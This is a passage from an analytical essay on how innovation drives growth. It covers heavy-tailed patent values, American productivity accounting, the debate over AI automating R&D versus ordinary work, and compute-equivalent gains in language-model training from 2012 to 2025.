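The measured shares can be placed on this scale by finding the exponent that would produce them.

| Evidence | Held by top 10% | Matching exponent |
|---|---|---|
| German renewals | 47% | 1.5 |
| British renewals | 56% | 1.3 |
| French renewals | 69% | 1.2 |
| PatVal-EU survey | 77% | 1.1 |
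| InnoS&T survey | 84% | 1.1 |
| Stock-market values | about 60% | 1.3 |
| Scherer and Harhoff's data sets | 48–93% | 1.5–1.0 |

The estimated exponents all lie between 1 and 1.5, so the top tenth of patents holds roughly half of the value or more. Citations are less concentrated than value. In the data that Kogan and colleagues used, a patent at the 99th percentile had 3.2 times as many citations as one at the 90th, after adjusting for year, which implies an exponent of about 2. If the same is true of scientific papers, measuring a field's lumpiness by its citations, as Hanson proposes, would understate how concentrated the value is.

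It is less clear that patent values follow a Pareto distribution. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, found that a lognormal distribution fitted the German patents better. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agree that the values look lognormal overall, but argue that the tail is heavier than a lognormal tail. In the stock-market data, a Pareto tail fitted to the range from the 90th to the 99th percentile would give the top 1 per cent of patents more than a third of the value, but they actually hold just over a fifth. So at least in those data, the tail gets thinner towards the very top, as a lognormal tail does.

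### Valuable patents and important ones

Even if a few patents hold most of the value, they need not be landmark discoveries. In 2001 Amazon received a patent for recommending products based on the contents of a customer's electronic shopping cart. Its shares rose 34 per cent in two days, adding $900 million to the company's value. The patent covered an incremental improvement to an online shop, and it was worth so much because the shop was large and growing.

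IESE Business School gives another example, a 2002 Coca-Cola patent for adding bubbles to drinks in a dispenser. It received only four citations in ten years but ranked in the top 1 per cent of its class for economic value. The school contrasts it with a patent filed in 2000 by Healthetech, a small company whose wearable health monitors were years ahead of their time.

Citations have their own problems as a measure of importance. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent had received only ten by 2018, while a five-year-old's patent on a way of swinging on a swing had eleven, some of them from patents on DNA. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, therefore compared the wording of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They counted a patent as important if it differed from earlier patents but resembled later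 ones:

**importance = similarity to patents of the next ten years ÷ similarity to patents of the previous five**

A word counts for more if few earlier patents used it. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was one of the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which thousands of later patents repeated, so it scores highly. A 1990 General Motors patent that also used the phrase scores lower because it resembles earlier patents as well as later ones. After adjusting for differences between years, Kelly and colleagues call the top-scoring 10 per cent of patents breakthroughs.

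To check the measure, they listed about 250 historically significant patents. On average, these ranked above 74 per cent of all patents on importance, but above only 54 per cent on citations. Adjusting both measures for the year narrows the gap to 78 against 75 per cent. The importance measure also misses some famous inventions, ranking Morse code and pasteurisation in the bottom fifth.

Breakthroughs by this measure were worth only slightly more on the stock market than other patents. Among patents of the same type that a company received in the same year, one at the 90th percentile of importance was worth less than 0.5 per cent more than the median one. The true link between importance and value could be stronger, because the stock-market method is poor at telling apart the values of patents within a company.

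### Breakthroughs and later productivity

Kelly and colleagues counted breakthroughs per person in each year and found three waves: 1870 to 1880, 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onwards. They tested whether productivity grew faster after breakthroughs increased, allowing for the total number of patents. Since 1948, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) in the breakthrough index was associated, after some delay, with TFP growth about 0.5 percentage points a year faster. In data from 1889 to 1957, the same increase was associated with output per hour growing 1.5 to 2 points a year faster. Industries with more breakthroughs also had faster productivity growth over the next five years.

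This is the most direct evidence in the patent literature that landmark discoveries matter for growth. But it rests on only three waves, and the third does not match the productivity figures well. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) cites estimates by the economist Robert Gordon that American TFP grew by 1.89 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, 1.03 per cent between 1994 and 2004, and 0.40 per cent between 2004 and 2014. The benefits of the latest wave may be slow to arrive, or the index may be too high because companies began to patent much more software. Kelly and colleagues warn that a surge of similar patents can make the first ones look influential.

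The test also does not show what share of growth came from breakthroughs. They make up a tenth of patents by definition, and a breakthrough may raise productivity mainly through the improvements that follow it, which raises the bookkeeping problem of how to divide the credit between them.

### What patent values leave out

A patent's value to its owner can be much larger or smaller than its benefit to society. Kogan and colleagues found that companies grew by an extra 2.5 to 4.6 per cent over five years after a one-standard-deviation increase in the value of their patents. When rivals had a similar increase, a company that did not innovate grew by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent less. So some of the private value came from taking business from competitors, as in Aghion and Howitt's model. Kogan and colleagues also found that the whole economy grew faster after years with more valuable patents, which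 suggests that society gained overall.

At the top of the distribution, private value could overstate or understate social value. A patent that mainly blocks competitors is worth more to its owner than to anyone else, but a landmark discovery may be worth far more to society than to its owner, because others can build on it and the patent expires. Social value could therefore be spread even more widely than private value, but none of these methods measures that spread.

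Patent data also miss many small improvements. Nearly two thirds of the 15,787 companies that Kogan and colleagues followed between 1950 and 2010 never filed a patent. Cornish engineers rarely patented their work either. If the top 1 per cent of patents held 40 per cent of all patent value, and unpatented improvements were worth as much in total as all patents, those top patents would hold only 20 per cent of the value of innovation.

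Several patents may also cover parts of a single invention. About 40 per cent of the patents in the InnoS&T survey were technically connected to others, so a valuable invention may consist of several improvements that work only in combination.

### More tries

Heavy tails affect how much automated research could achieve by simply trying more things. Suppose a laboratory tests N designs chosen at random and keeps the best one. The best of N is typically about as good as a design that only one in N exceeds. Setting (m ÷ x)^a equal to 1 ÷ N gives:

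**best of N tries ≈ m × N^(1/a)**

Ten times as many tries therefore make the best result 8 times better if a is 1.1, 4.6 times better if a is 1.5, and 2.2 times better if a is 3.

With a thin tail, the gain is much smaller. In an exponential distribution, for example, the best result grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tries. Going from 1,000 tries to 10,000 improves it by a third, and going from a million to ten million improves it by a sixth.

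A lognormal distribution lies in between, so its fit to the patent data matters. With the spread in the PatVal-EU survey, going from 100 tries to 1,000 makes the best result 4.7 times better, but going from a million to ten million makes it only 2.5 times better. An AI system could make enough tries to reach the part of the curve where the two distributions imply very different results and there are hardly any data.

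All of this assumes that only the best result counts, as it does when a company picks one design for a product. But when inventions serve different purposes, their value adds up. If a laboratory looks for treatments for a thousand different diseases instead of a hundred, it can expect about ten times the total benefit, regardless of how heavy the tail is.

The total would still be hard to predict. Running 100 times as many projects makes the average result about 10 times more predictable if the tails are thin, but only about 4.6 times more predictable if the tail exponent is 1.5. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that funders often need to support many projects, and should judge a programme by its few big successes rather than by how many projects fail. A few hundred results may therefore not be enough to tell whether an automated laboratory is better than a human one.

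### Growth as a search for better ideas

Economists have based theories of growth on the same mathematics. Cunningham describes a 1997 model by Samuel Kortum in which each research attempt is a random draw and the economy uses the best technology found so far. If there is a limit to how good a technology can be, growth eventually stops. If the distribution of draws has an exponential tail, technology improves with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the tail is Pareto, each doubling of the total number of attempts improves technology by the same percentage.

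Even with a Pareto tail, a fixed number of researchers cannot keep growth constant, because the total number of attempts takes longer and longer to double. The result is the same equation that Bloom and colleagues used for chips, with the tail exponent a in place of β. Their β for the whole American economy is above 3, which would correspond to a much thinner tail than the exponents of 1 to 1.5 found for patents. The two can differ because one patent may be worth ten times as much as another only because its market is ten times larger, so it would be a mistake to use the patent exponents in a growth forecast.

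The Pareto version also has an odd implication for landmark discoveries: successes become rarer, but not smaller. The chance that the nth attempt beats all earlier ones is 1 in n. But with an exponent of 1.5, 35 per cent of new records are at least twice as good as the old one, however advanced the technology already is. Solar panels and chips did not progress like this. Cunningham also points out that if draws were purely random, a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer.

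A second group of models treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. In Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the number of possible combinations grows so fast that the ability to test them becomes the limit. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) combines this idea with Kortum's approach. With 10 ingredients, each either in or out of a recipe, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible recipes, and with 20 there are about a million.

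If quality has an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to the logarithm of 2^N, and so to N, the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, so does the quality of the best recipe, even without a heavy tail. As Cunningham explains, Jones's model produces more good ideas over time, each a smaller improvement on the last. Kortum's model with a Pareto tail produces fewer, larger ones. Both models can generate steady growth, so a smooth growth curve alone doesn't show which kind of innovation produced it.

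Jones's result holds only if people search all the recipes. With 300 ingredients, there are more recipes than atoms in the observable universe, so in practice someone has to choose which ones to test.

### When prediction beats more tries

Agrawal and colleagues model AI as a tool for making that choice. In their model, the number of discoveries depends on how many combinations of ideas a researcher can form and on a parameter θ, which measures how well the researcher can search them. If θ is zero, a researcher who knows 40 ideas instead of 20 makes twice as many discoveries, although there are about a million times as many combinations. If θ is 0.1, knowing 40 ideas instead of 20 leads to five times as many discoveries.

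They give the example of Atomwise, a company whose AI predicts which molecules are worth investigating as drugs. In their model, better prediction speeds up growth only temporarily, because they assume that the search eventually becomes too complex for any method. If θ stayed above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. The long-run forecast therefore depends on an assumption for which they offer no direct evidence.

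Cunningham argues that AI cannot help if good ideas are scattered at random, because past results then give it nothing to learn from. The search for unknown viruses is close to this case, as were parts of the search for better penicillin moulds. In protein folding, by contrast, each result helps to predict even quite different cases, so AI should help a great deal. Cunningham also describes an intermediate case, in which each result helps to predict only very similar cases and a simple rule is enough to make those predictions.

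Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, compares research to walking down a corridor and opening doors, most of which lead to broom cupboards. AI can help predict what is behind them. Google DeepMind's GNoME, an AI system for finding new materials, predicted about ten times as many stable materials as were previously known, though someone still has to make and test them. AI may also search further afield than people do. Jones cites evidence that researchers' papers have less impact the further they move from their earlier work, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s.

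Suppose there are 1,000 candidate drugs, 20 of them exceptional, and a laboratory can test 100. Testing at random will find two exceptional drugs on average. If an AI system picks 100 candidates that include 10 of the exceptional ones, the laboratory will find as many as it would, on average, by testing 500 at random. If the system picks 100 that include only one, the laboratory would do better to choose at random, even if the other 99 are better than average. This could easily happen, because past results include few exceptional drugs and a system trained on them may learn mainly to recognise ordinary good ones.

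Even with perfect prediction, the laboratory could find only 20 exceptional drugs here, ten times as many as with random testing. To find more, it would need new candidates, which AI may also be able to propose cheaply.

The saving also depends on the cost of a test. If a test costs $10, avoiding 400 tests saves $4,000. If it costs $1 million, avoiding 400 saves $400 million. Prediction therefore saves the most where tests are expensive, as in drug trials and the training of large AI models, provided there are enough past results to learn from. Cunningham disagrees with the view, which he attributes to Google's Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis, that AI will be useful only where people can check results cheaply.

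## American productivity growth: better products, new products and the share of formal R&D

Most companies never file a patent, so patent values leave out a large part of the economy. Employment records and the national productivity accounts cover nearly all of it. Economists have used employment records to estimate how much American growth comes from firms improving products they already sell, and the productivity accounts to estimate how much comes from formal R&D.

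### Inferring innovation from jobs

In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) divide innovation into three kinds: a firm can improve its own product, take over a rival's market with a better product (which economists call creative destruction), or add a product that replaces nothing. In a 2017 presentation, Garcia-Macia and colleagues used the Boeing 777 to illustrate the first two, because it improved on Boeing's own 747 and also competed with the Airbus A340.

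No data set lists the products of every American firm, so the estimates are based on census records of employment at private firms between 1983 and 2013. The model assumes that a better product sells more and therefore needs more workers. In the model, employment on a product rises with the cube of its quality.

Suppose two firms have 100 workers and one product each. If the first makes its own product 7.5 per cent better, it grows to about 124 workers (100 × 1.075³), leaving aside the effect of rising wages. If it instead makes a 7.5 per cent better version of the *second* firm's product, which is creative destruction, it grows to about 224 workers and the second firm closes. Because creative destruction moves far more jobs for the same improvement, large jumps in employment and closures suggest creative destruction, while small changes suggest that firms are improving their own products.

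The records show a mixture of creative destruction and firms improving their own products. Garcia-Macia and colleagues calculate that if firms only improved their own products, none would ever close or lose more than about a quarter of its workers in five years, yet many do. If creative destruction were the only source of growth, there would be fewer modest expansions than the records show. Firms that grew by less than a factor of three over five years created about a third of all new jobs. With creative destruction alone, large firms would also hardly ever close, because rivals would have to take over all their products at once. About 6 per cent of large firms closed each year, not far below the 8 per cent for small ones.

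The 2018 version of the paper gives these shares of TFP growth:

| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Firms replacing rivals' products | 28% | 28% | 23% |
| New products | 13% | 9% | 5% |

The last row is the least convincing. Average firm size hardly changed, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues infer the number of new products from growth in total employment, which slowed from 2.4 to 0.5 per cent a year. Slower population growth would have had the same effect on the estimate.

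The model also underestimates the share of new jobs that came from firms that grew less than threefold, putting it at 21 per cent for 2003–2013 when the true figure was 36 per cent. This suggests that it understates how much firms improve their own products. But a check on manufacturing gives evidence against this. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues calculated what job changes would have been if only productivity had affected them, the share of new jobs from these smaller expansions fell from 50 to 32 per cent.

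### A different split among firms with patents

Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, combined census records with patents and reached a very different result. They distinguish internal innovations, which improve a firm's existing products, from external ones, which gain it new product lines, often by taking them from a rival. Citations help separate the two because a firm that builds on its own earlier work tends to cite its own patents.

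The next table regroups the shares from the first study so that they match Akcigit and Kerr's categories.

| Source of growth | Garcia-Macia and colleagues, 1983–2013 | Akcigit and Kerr, 1982–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Established firms improving their own products | 59–73% | 20% |
| Established firms winning or adding other products | 7–14% | 55% |
| New firms | 21–32% | 26% |

Both studies attribute about three quarters of growth to established firms. They disagree about what those firms were doing.

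Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of firms. Akcigit and Kerr studied 23,927 firms that had received at least one patent, which leaves out most restaurants, beauty salons and grocers. About 14 per cent of their firms had more than 500 employees at some point, compared with 0.3 per cent in the whole economy. Most of the census data that Garcia-Macia and colleagues used covers services and retail, where improvements such as reorganising a shop's stockroom are not patented.

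The studies also treat the size of innovations differently. Garcia-Macia and colleagues assume that an improvement is equally large on average whether the product's owner or a rival makes it. By their estimate, owners made 69 per cent of the improvements to existing products in 1983–1993 and rivals 31 per cent, so each group gets credit for roughly that share of the resulting growth. Akcigit and Kerr let the sizes vary. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the studies, because at those frequencies rivals' improvements would have to be about nine times as large as owners' to reduce the owners' share to 20 per cent.

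### Why own-product improvement is only a rough guide

The first study classifies innovations by who owns the product, not by how new the idea is, so it doesn't show that incremental improvement produces 60 to 70 per cent of growth. If Boeing replaced the jet engine with something radically different, that would count as improving its own product. A supermarket that takes customers from its neighbour by charging slightly less would count as creative destruction, and a new restaurant might count as a new product.

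Landmark discoveries also spread through the economy as small improvements. A hotel that introduced online booking improved its service only modestly, but it could not have done so without the computer and the internet.

The model also could not have detected a few very large advances. It assumes that the sizes of improvements follow a Pareto distribution, so an average improvement of about 7.5 per cent implies an exponent of about 15, compared with 1 to 1.5 for patent values. With that exponent, only about one improvement in 500 is 50 per cent or larger. Because this rarity follows from the assumed distribution, it is not evidence that landmark discoveries are unimportant.

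### The case for automating ordinary work

Neither study estimates how much of the improvement came from formal R&D. That share is central to *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The essay responds to the heads of AI companies, including Amodei, who expect much of AI's benefit to come through research.

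US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 0.8 percentage points of this. Private R&D accounted for 0.2 of those 0.8 points, and government R&D for an estimated 0.2 or so more. On these figures, R&D explains half of TFP growth but only a fifth of labour productivity growth. Capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings per worker, explains about half of labour productivity growth. Better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

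The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D. Capital contributes 50 per cent of labour productivity growth and private R&D 10 per cent, the same five-to-one ratio, which Erdil and Barnett take as support for their estimate.

They also compare research with labour in general. The elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6, so 10 per cent more labour produces about 6 per cent more output. They put the elasticity for R&D at roughly a fifth of that. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. The larger economy could then invest more and learn more from practice, and might eventually grow at least ten times as fast as it does today.

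They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. Others, such as preparing tissue samples, require hands and equipment. By the time AI can do the whole job, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs too. They doubt that automating AI research alone would greatly speed up AI, partly because experiments need scarce computing power.

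Erdil and Barnett still accept that a technology used only to automate R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they claim that the same technology would be worth more in other uses.

### What the official figure counts

Their figures for private R&D match the official ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2024) gives TFP growth of 0.8 per cent a year for 1987–2022 and an R&D contribution of 0.2 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) extends the series to 2024 and revises TFP growth to 0.9. It divides the growth of labour productivity as follows:

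| Source | Percentage points a year, 1987–2024 |
|---|---|
| Computers and other information equipment | 0.3 |
| Software and artistic works | 0.2 |
| R&D, as an asset of the firms that own it | 0.1 |
| Other capital | 0.2 |
| A more educated and experienced workforce | 0.3 |
| TFP: spillovers from private R&D | 0.2 |
| TFP: everything else | 0.7 |
| **Labour productivity growth** | **2.0** |

The 0.2 points cover only spillovers, the benefits of privately funded R&D to firms other than the one that paid. The benefit to the firm that paid appears under capital, because the accounts treat R&D as an investment, like a machine. Adding this benefit raises the contribution of private R&D to 0.3 points.

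The 0.2 also depends heavily on the assumption, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012), that private R&D has a spillover return of 30 per cent a year. In the agency's *Contribution (1987-2019) and Stocks (1963-2019) of Research and Development (R&D)*, the stock of private research grew by about $71 billion in 2019. Thirty per cent of that is $21 billion, or 0.15 per cent of the sector's output. A return of 60 per cent would double the contribution. The agency chose 30 per cent after reviewing many studies, but the result is not independent evidence that the returns to research are modest.

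Government R&D is even harder to assess. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes a return of only 10 per cent, because much public research has no commercial purpose. On that assumption, it estimates in *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* that government R&D contributed 0.05 points a year for 1987–2016. Erdil and Barnett instead use an estimate that public R&D accounts for a quarter of TFP growth, a figure that also appears in Fieldhouse and Mertens's 2024 summary, *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*.

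In the full study, *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Fieldhouse and Mertens examined major changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War. To isolate the effect of research, they looked for changes that Congress had not made in response to the economy, then followed productivity for 15 years. A budget increase that raised the government's stock of R&D by 1 per cent eventually raised TFP by about 0.2 per cent. The estimate fell to about 0.11 per cent after they allowed for the roads, schools and other infrastructure that governments built at the same time. They found no clear effect from defence research.

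The December 2025 version of the study lowers the share of TFP growth from a quarter to a fifth. A fifth of 0.9 points is still about 0.2, so this barely affects Erdil and Barnett's calculation. However, the fifth is an average for the whole postwar period, and the share since 1988 may be different.

Individual projects also vary widely around the average. In its technical note, the agency reasons that if most public research adds little to measured productivity, the occasional successes must be extremely valuable, and it mentions the government's role in creating the internet. The patent data show the same heavy-tailed pattern.

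In total, R&D accounts for about 0.5 of the 2.0 percentage points of labour productivity growth. This is a quarter, slightly more than Erdil and Barnett's estimate of a fifth.

### Investment that depends on new technology

Capital deepening is a more serious problem for their argument. When an office replaces its old computers with faster ones, the accounts attribute much of the benefit to an increase in the office's capital rather than to the work of the engineers who made the chips faster. The technical note concedes this, explaining that growth accounting covers only the immediate causes of growth.

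Without new technology, firms would also run out of worthwhile investments. A second oven may help a bakery a lot, but a tenth identical oven will probably sit idle. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) relies on the standard result that income per person stops growing in the long run if productivity does.

If all capital deepening depends on TFP growth, R&D contributes more to labour productivity growth than Erdil and Barnett estimate. In their figures, labour productivity grew by 1.9 points a year. About 0.3 points came from a more educated and experienced workforce, and the other 1.6 from TFP growth and capital deepening. If R&D explains half of TFP growth, it also explains half of the investment that follows, so it contributes 0.8 points in total. This is about 40 per cent of labour productivity growth, twice their estimate. That share is probably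 too high, because some investment would have continued for a while without new technology.

The same adjustment also increases the credit for improvements made outside R&D. It strengthens the case that innovation matters more than accumulation, but it doesn't show that the innovation came from research departments.

Charles Jones's growth equation goes further and assumes that research produces all TFP growth, and so nearly all long-run growth. Erdil and Barnett object that Bloom and colleagues, who used the equation, do not support this assumption. The equation would work equally well if "research effort" included all attempts to find a better method, including those nobody recorded as R&D.

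### Small share, high return

R&D can account for a small share of growth and still be an excellent investment, because it also accounts for a small share of spending. Jones and Summers show this by imagining that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves a year's research budget, but every later improvement arrives a year late. The benefit of research is therefore:

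**benefit per dollar = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ share of income spent on research**

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year, and the country spends about 2.7 per cent of its income on R&D. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, each dollar spent on R&D returns about $13 ((0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027).

This calculation assumes that R&D produces all growth in income per person. If R&D produced only a fifth, as Erdil and Barnett estimate, each dollar would still return about $2.70. Jones and Summers also adjust for delays, investment costs and learning by doing, which lower the return, and for health benefits and gains to other countries, which raise it. ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank, puts the adjusted figure at about $5. Jones and Summers call the returns "enormous" if formal R&D drives most productivity gains and "merely large" if a much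 broader set of efforts does.

These are average returns, and additional research could be worth less. But other evidence also suggests that the country does too little research. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1997), Charles Jones and Williams argue that existing estimates, which range from 30 to over 100 per cent a year, are a lower bound on the return to society. (Summers's co-author is Benjamin Jones.) In the 1998 published version, they conclude that the best level of R&D spending is at least two to four times the actual level. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140 to 210 per cent on government research outside defence.

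If these estimates are even roughly right, the five-to-one ratio of spending on capital and R&D is a poor guide to their relative value. Companies decide how much research to do based on their own profits, which exclude the benefits to everyone else. Erdil and Barnett mention that research may have these wider benefits but doubt that they are large enough to change their conclusion. Their prediction about what companies will do with AI is more convincing, because a company that keeps little of the benefit from its research has a reason to use AI for ordinary work, even if society would gain more from the research.

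### Where an additional AI worker would add most

Erdil and Barnett's own elasticities suggest that extra labour is worth more in research. Research accounts for about a twentieth of all spending on labour, so enough AI workers to expand the whole workforce by 5 per cent could instead double research labour.

| Use of the AI workers | Eventual gain in output |
|---|---|
| Ordinary jobs (elasticity 0.6) | 3% |
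| Research, at Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of about 0.12 | 9% |
| Research, at the elasticity of 0.3 that they derive from Bloom and colleagues | 23% |

The figures for research are optimistic because they include a doubling of laboratories, materials and test equipment, although AI workers supply only labour, and because they leave out delay. In Bloom and colleagues' model, reaching half of the 23 per cent would take ten to twenty years. Doubling research would add less than 1 per cent in the first year, while ordinary workers would add their 3 per cent almost immediately.

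Even so, if one ignores the delay and the need for equipment, output would eventually be highest with between a sixth and a third of all labour in research, instead of a twentieth. Most workers, human or AI, would still do ordinary jobs. So Erdil and Barnett could be right that ordinary work will supply most of AI's total value, even if the next AI worker would be more useful in research.

Their argument about timing is also open to question. Unlike medical research, AI research involves very little physical work. AI researchers also earn high salaries, so companies have a strong incentive to automate their work, even with systems that are expensive to run. Many kinds of research can also tolerate a failure rate that would be unacceptable in surgery. A system that produces nine useless ideas and one excellent one may be valuable to a research team.

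Output also doesn't capture everything that research is worth. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than its sales would add to GDP, and a government might value faster research on weapons or chips for strategic reasons, even if automating shops and offices would produce more growth.

### Improvement outside R&D departments

Subtracting spillovers from private R&D and the estimate for public R&D leaves about 0.5 of the 0.9 percentage points of annual TFP growth. Small improvements by workers and managers may explain only part of this remainder, since TFP also captures economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. Research may also explain some of it, if the true returns are higher than the agency assumes.

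Suppose, though, that none of the 0.5 points comes from R&D. If automation multiplied R&D's contribution by ten and nothing else changed, TFP would grow by 4.5 per cent a year (0.4 × 10 + 0.5), five times as fast as now. If it only doubled that contribution, TFP growth would rise from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent. A large contribution from outside R&D therefore reduces the benefit of automating research but does not eliminate it. The greater risk is that the rest of the economy fails to keep up with the research.

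What counts as R&D also depends partly on how companies keep their accounts. An engineer who redesigns a production line may do much the same work as a colleague in the laboratory, but the company may record only the colleague's wages as R&D. The Cornish engineers had no research budget. An AI system that can do formal R&D could probably do much of this unrecorded engineering too, if companies gave it access to their factories and data.

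Other improvements depend on long experience with particular machines or customers, as when solar manufacturers gradually learned to produce fewer faulty panels. An AI system might have to do the ordinary work, or at least observe it closely, before it could find such improvements. Automating that work would then be one way to automate innovation.

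## Language-model training, 2012 to 2025

AI researchers can rebuild an old language-model method, use it and a new one to train models on the same text, and compare the results. This is close to rerunning history without a particular invention, which economists cannot do when they study how the computer affected American growth.

A language model learns by predicting text. At each point in a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Researchers score the model by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gives the correct token a 1 in 200 chance has a loss of ln(200) ≈ 5.3.

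Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 10 million parameters on 200 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

Loss falls fairly predictably as compute rises, so a better method can be valued by the compute it saves:

**compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, for the same performance**

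If the old method takes 8 × 10^16 FLOP to reach a given loss and the new one takes 2 × 10^16, the gain is a factor of 4. Like coal per horsepower-hour, this measures the use of only one input. It also leaves out changes that make a model more useful without lowering its loss, such as training it to follow instructions.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which loss depends on model size, the amount of training text and the date. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. On that trend, it would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023.

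Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive, and their data showed no gain as large as 10,000-fold. The halving time could also have been anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which implies a total gain over nine years of between about 200-fold and 3-million-fold.

By their equation, the transformer, introduced in 2017, accounted for only a 7.2-fold gain, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. The rest looked like a steady stream of smaller improvements, much as Hanson would expect. But they assumed that better methods save about the same proportion of compute in small models as in large ones.

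### Swapping out one part at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by experiment. They took a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | What the component does | Gain |
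|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the model where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the numbers within a layer | 1.17 |
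| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Normalises with a simpler formula | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set how fast the parameters change during training | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the separate gains for activation, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule gives a factor of 3.55, but changing all four together gave only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components work better together, so an old component does worse in a new model than it did in an old one. If so, multiplying the gains from separate tests exaggerates the value of small improvements.

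They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer's gain was only 7.9-fold. Adding other papers' estimates for improvements they had not tested themselves, including better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

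### A gain that grows with compute

Much of the shortfall disappears if the transformer's advantage grows with scale. To find out whether it does, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers with 2017-style components at a range of sizes. They then fitted a curve to each design:

**loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)**

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss any model could reach, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A larger α means loss falls faster as compute rises.

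| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have similar slopes, so the newer components help by about the same proportion at any scale. The LSTM's slope is clearly flatter, which makes the transformer a scale-dependent innovation, one whose advantage grows with the amount of compute used. Setting the LSTM and retro curves equal gives a transformer gain proportional to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33, which roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

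For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues assume a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that budget, the retro transformer's loss is 0.81 above the minimum. An LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the same loss, or 1,400 times as much. Using unrounded numbers, they get 1,309 times.

Part of this gain comes from a better balance between data and model size. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Amodei, advised putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. With 10,000 times more compute, a developer following the older advice would train a model about 830 times larger on 12 times as much text, while one following the newer rule would increase both by a factor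 of 100.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this correction from DeepMind's loss equation, on the assumption that developers had followed the older advice. Their reconstruction for 2023 is:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing data and model size | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 12% |
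| **All together** | **about 3,360** | **100%** |

The transformer and rebalancing together account for 88 per cent of the gain on a log scale (ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) ≈ 7.17 ÷ 8.12). Only the transformer looks like a landmark discovery, because rebalancing corrected a mistaken rule about how to use an existing design.

"Everything else" combines the 1.33 from newer components with an estimate of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which divide the network into many parts and use only a few for each token. That 2 may be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites estimates of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20. The two estimates don't agree well, but both suggest that this gain also grows with scale.

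### How far to trust the reconstruction

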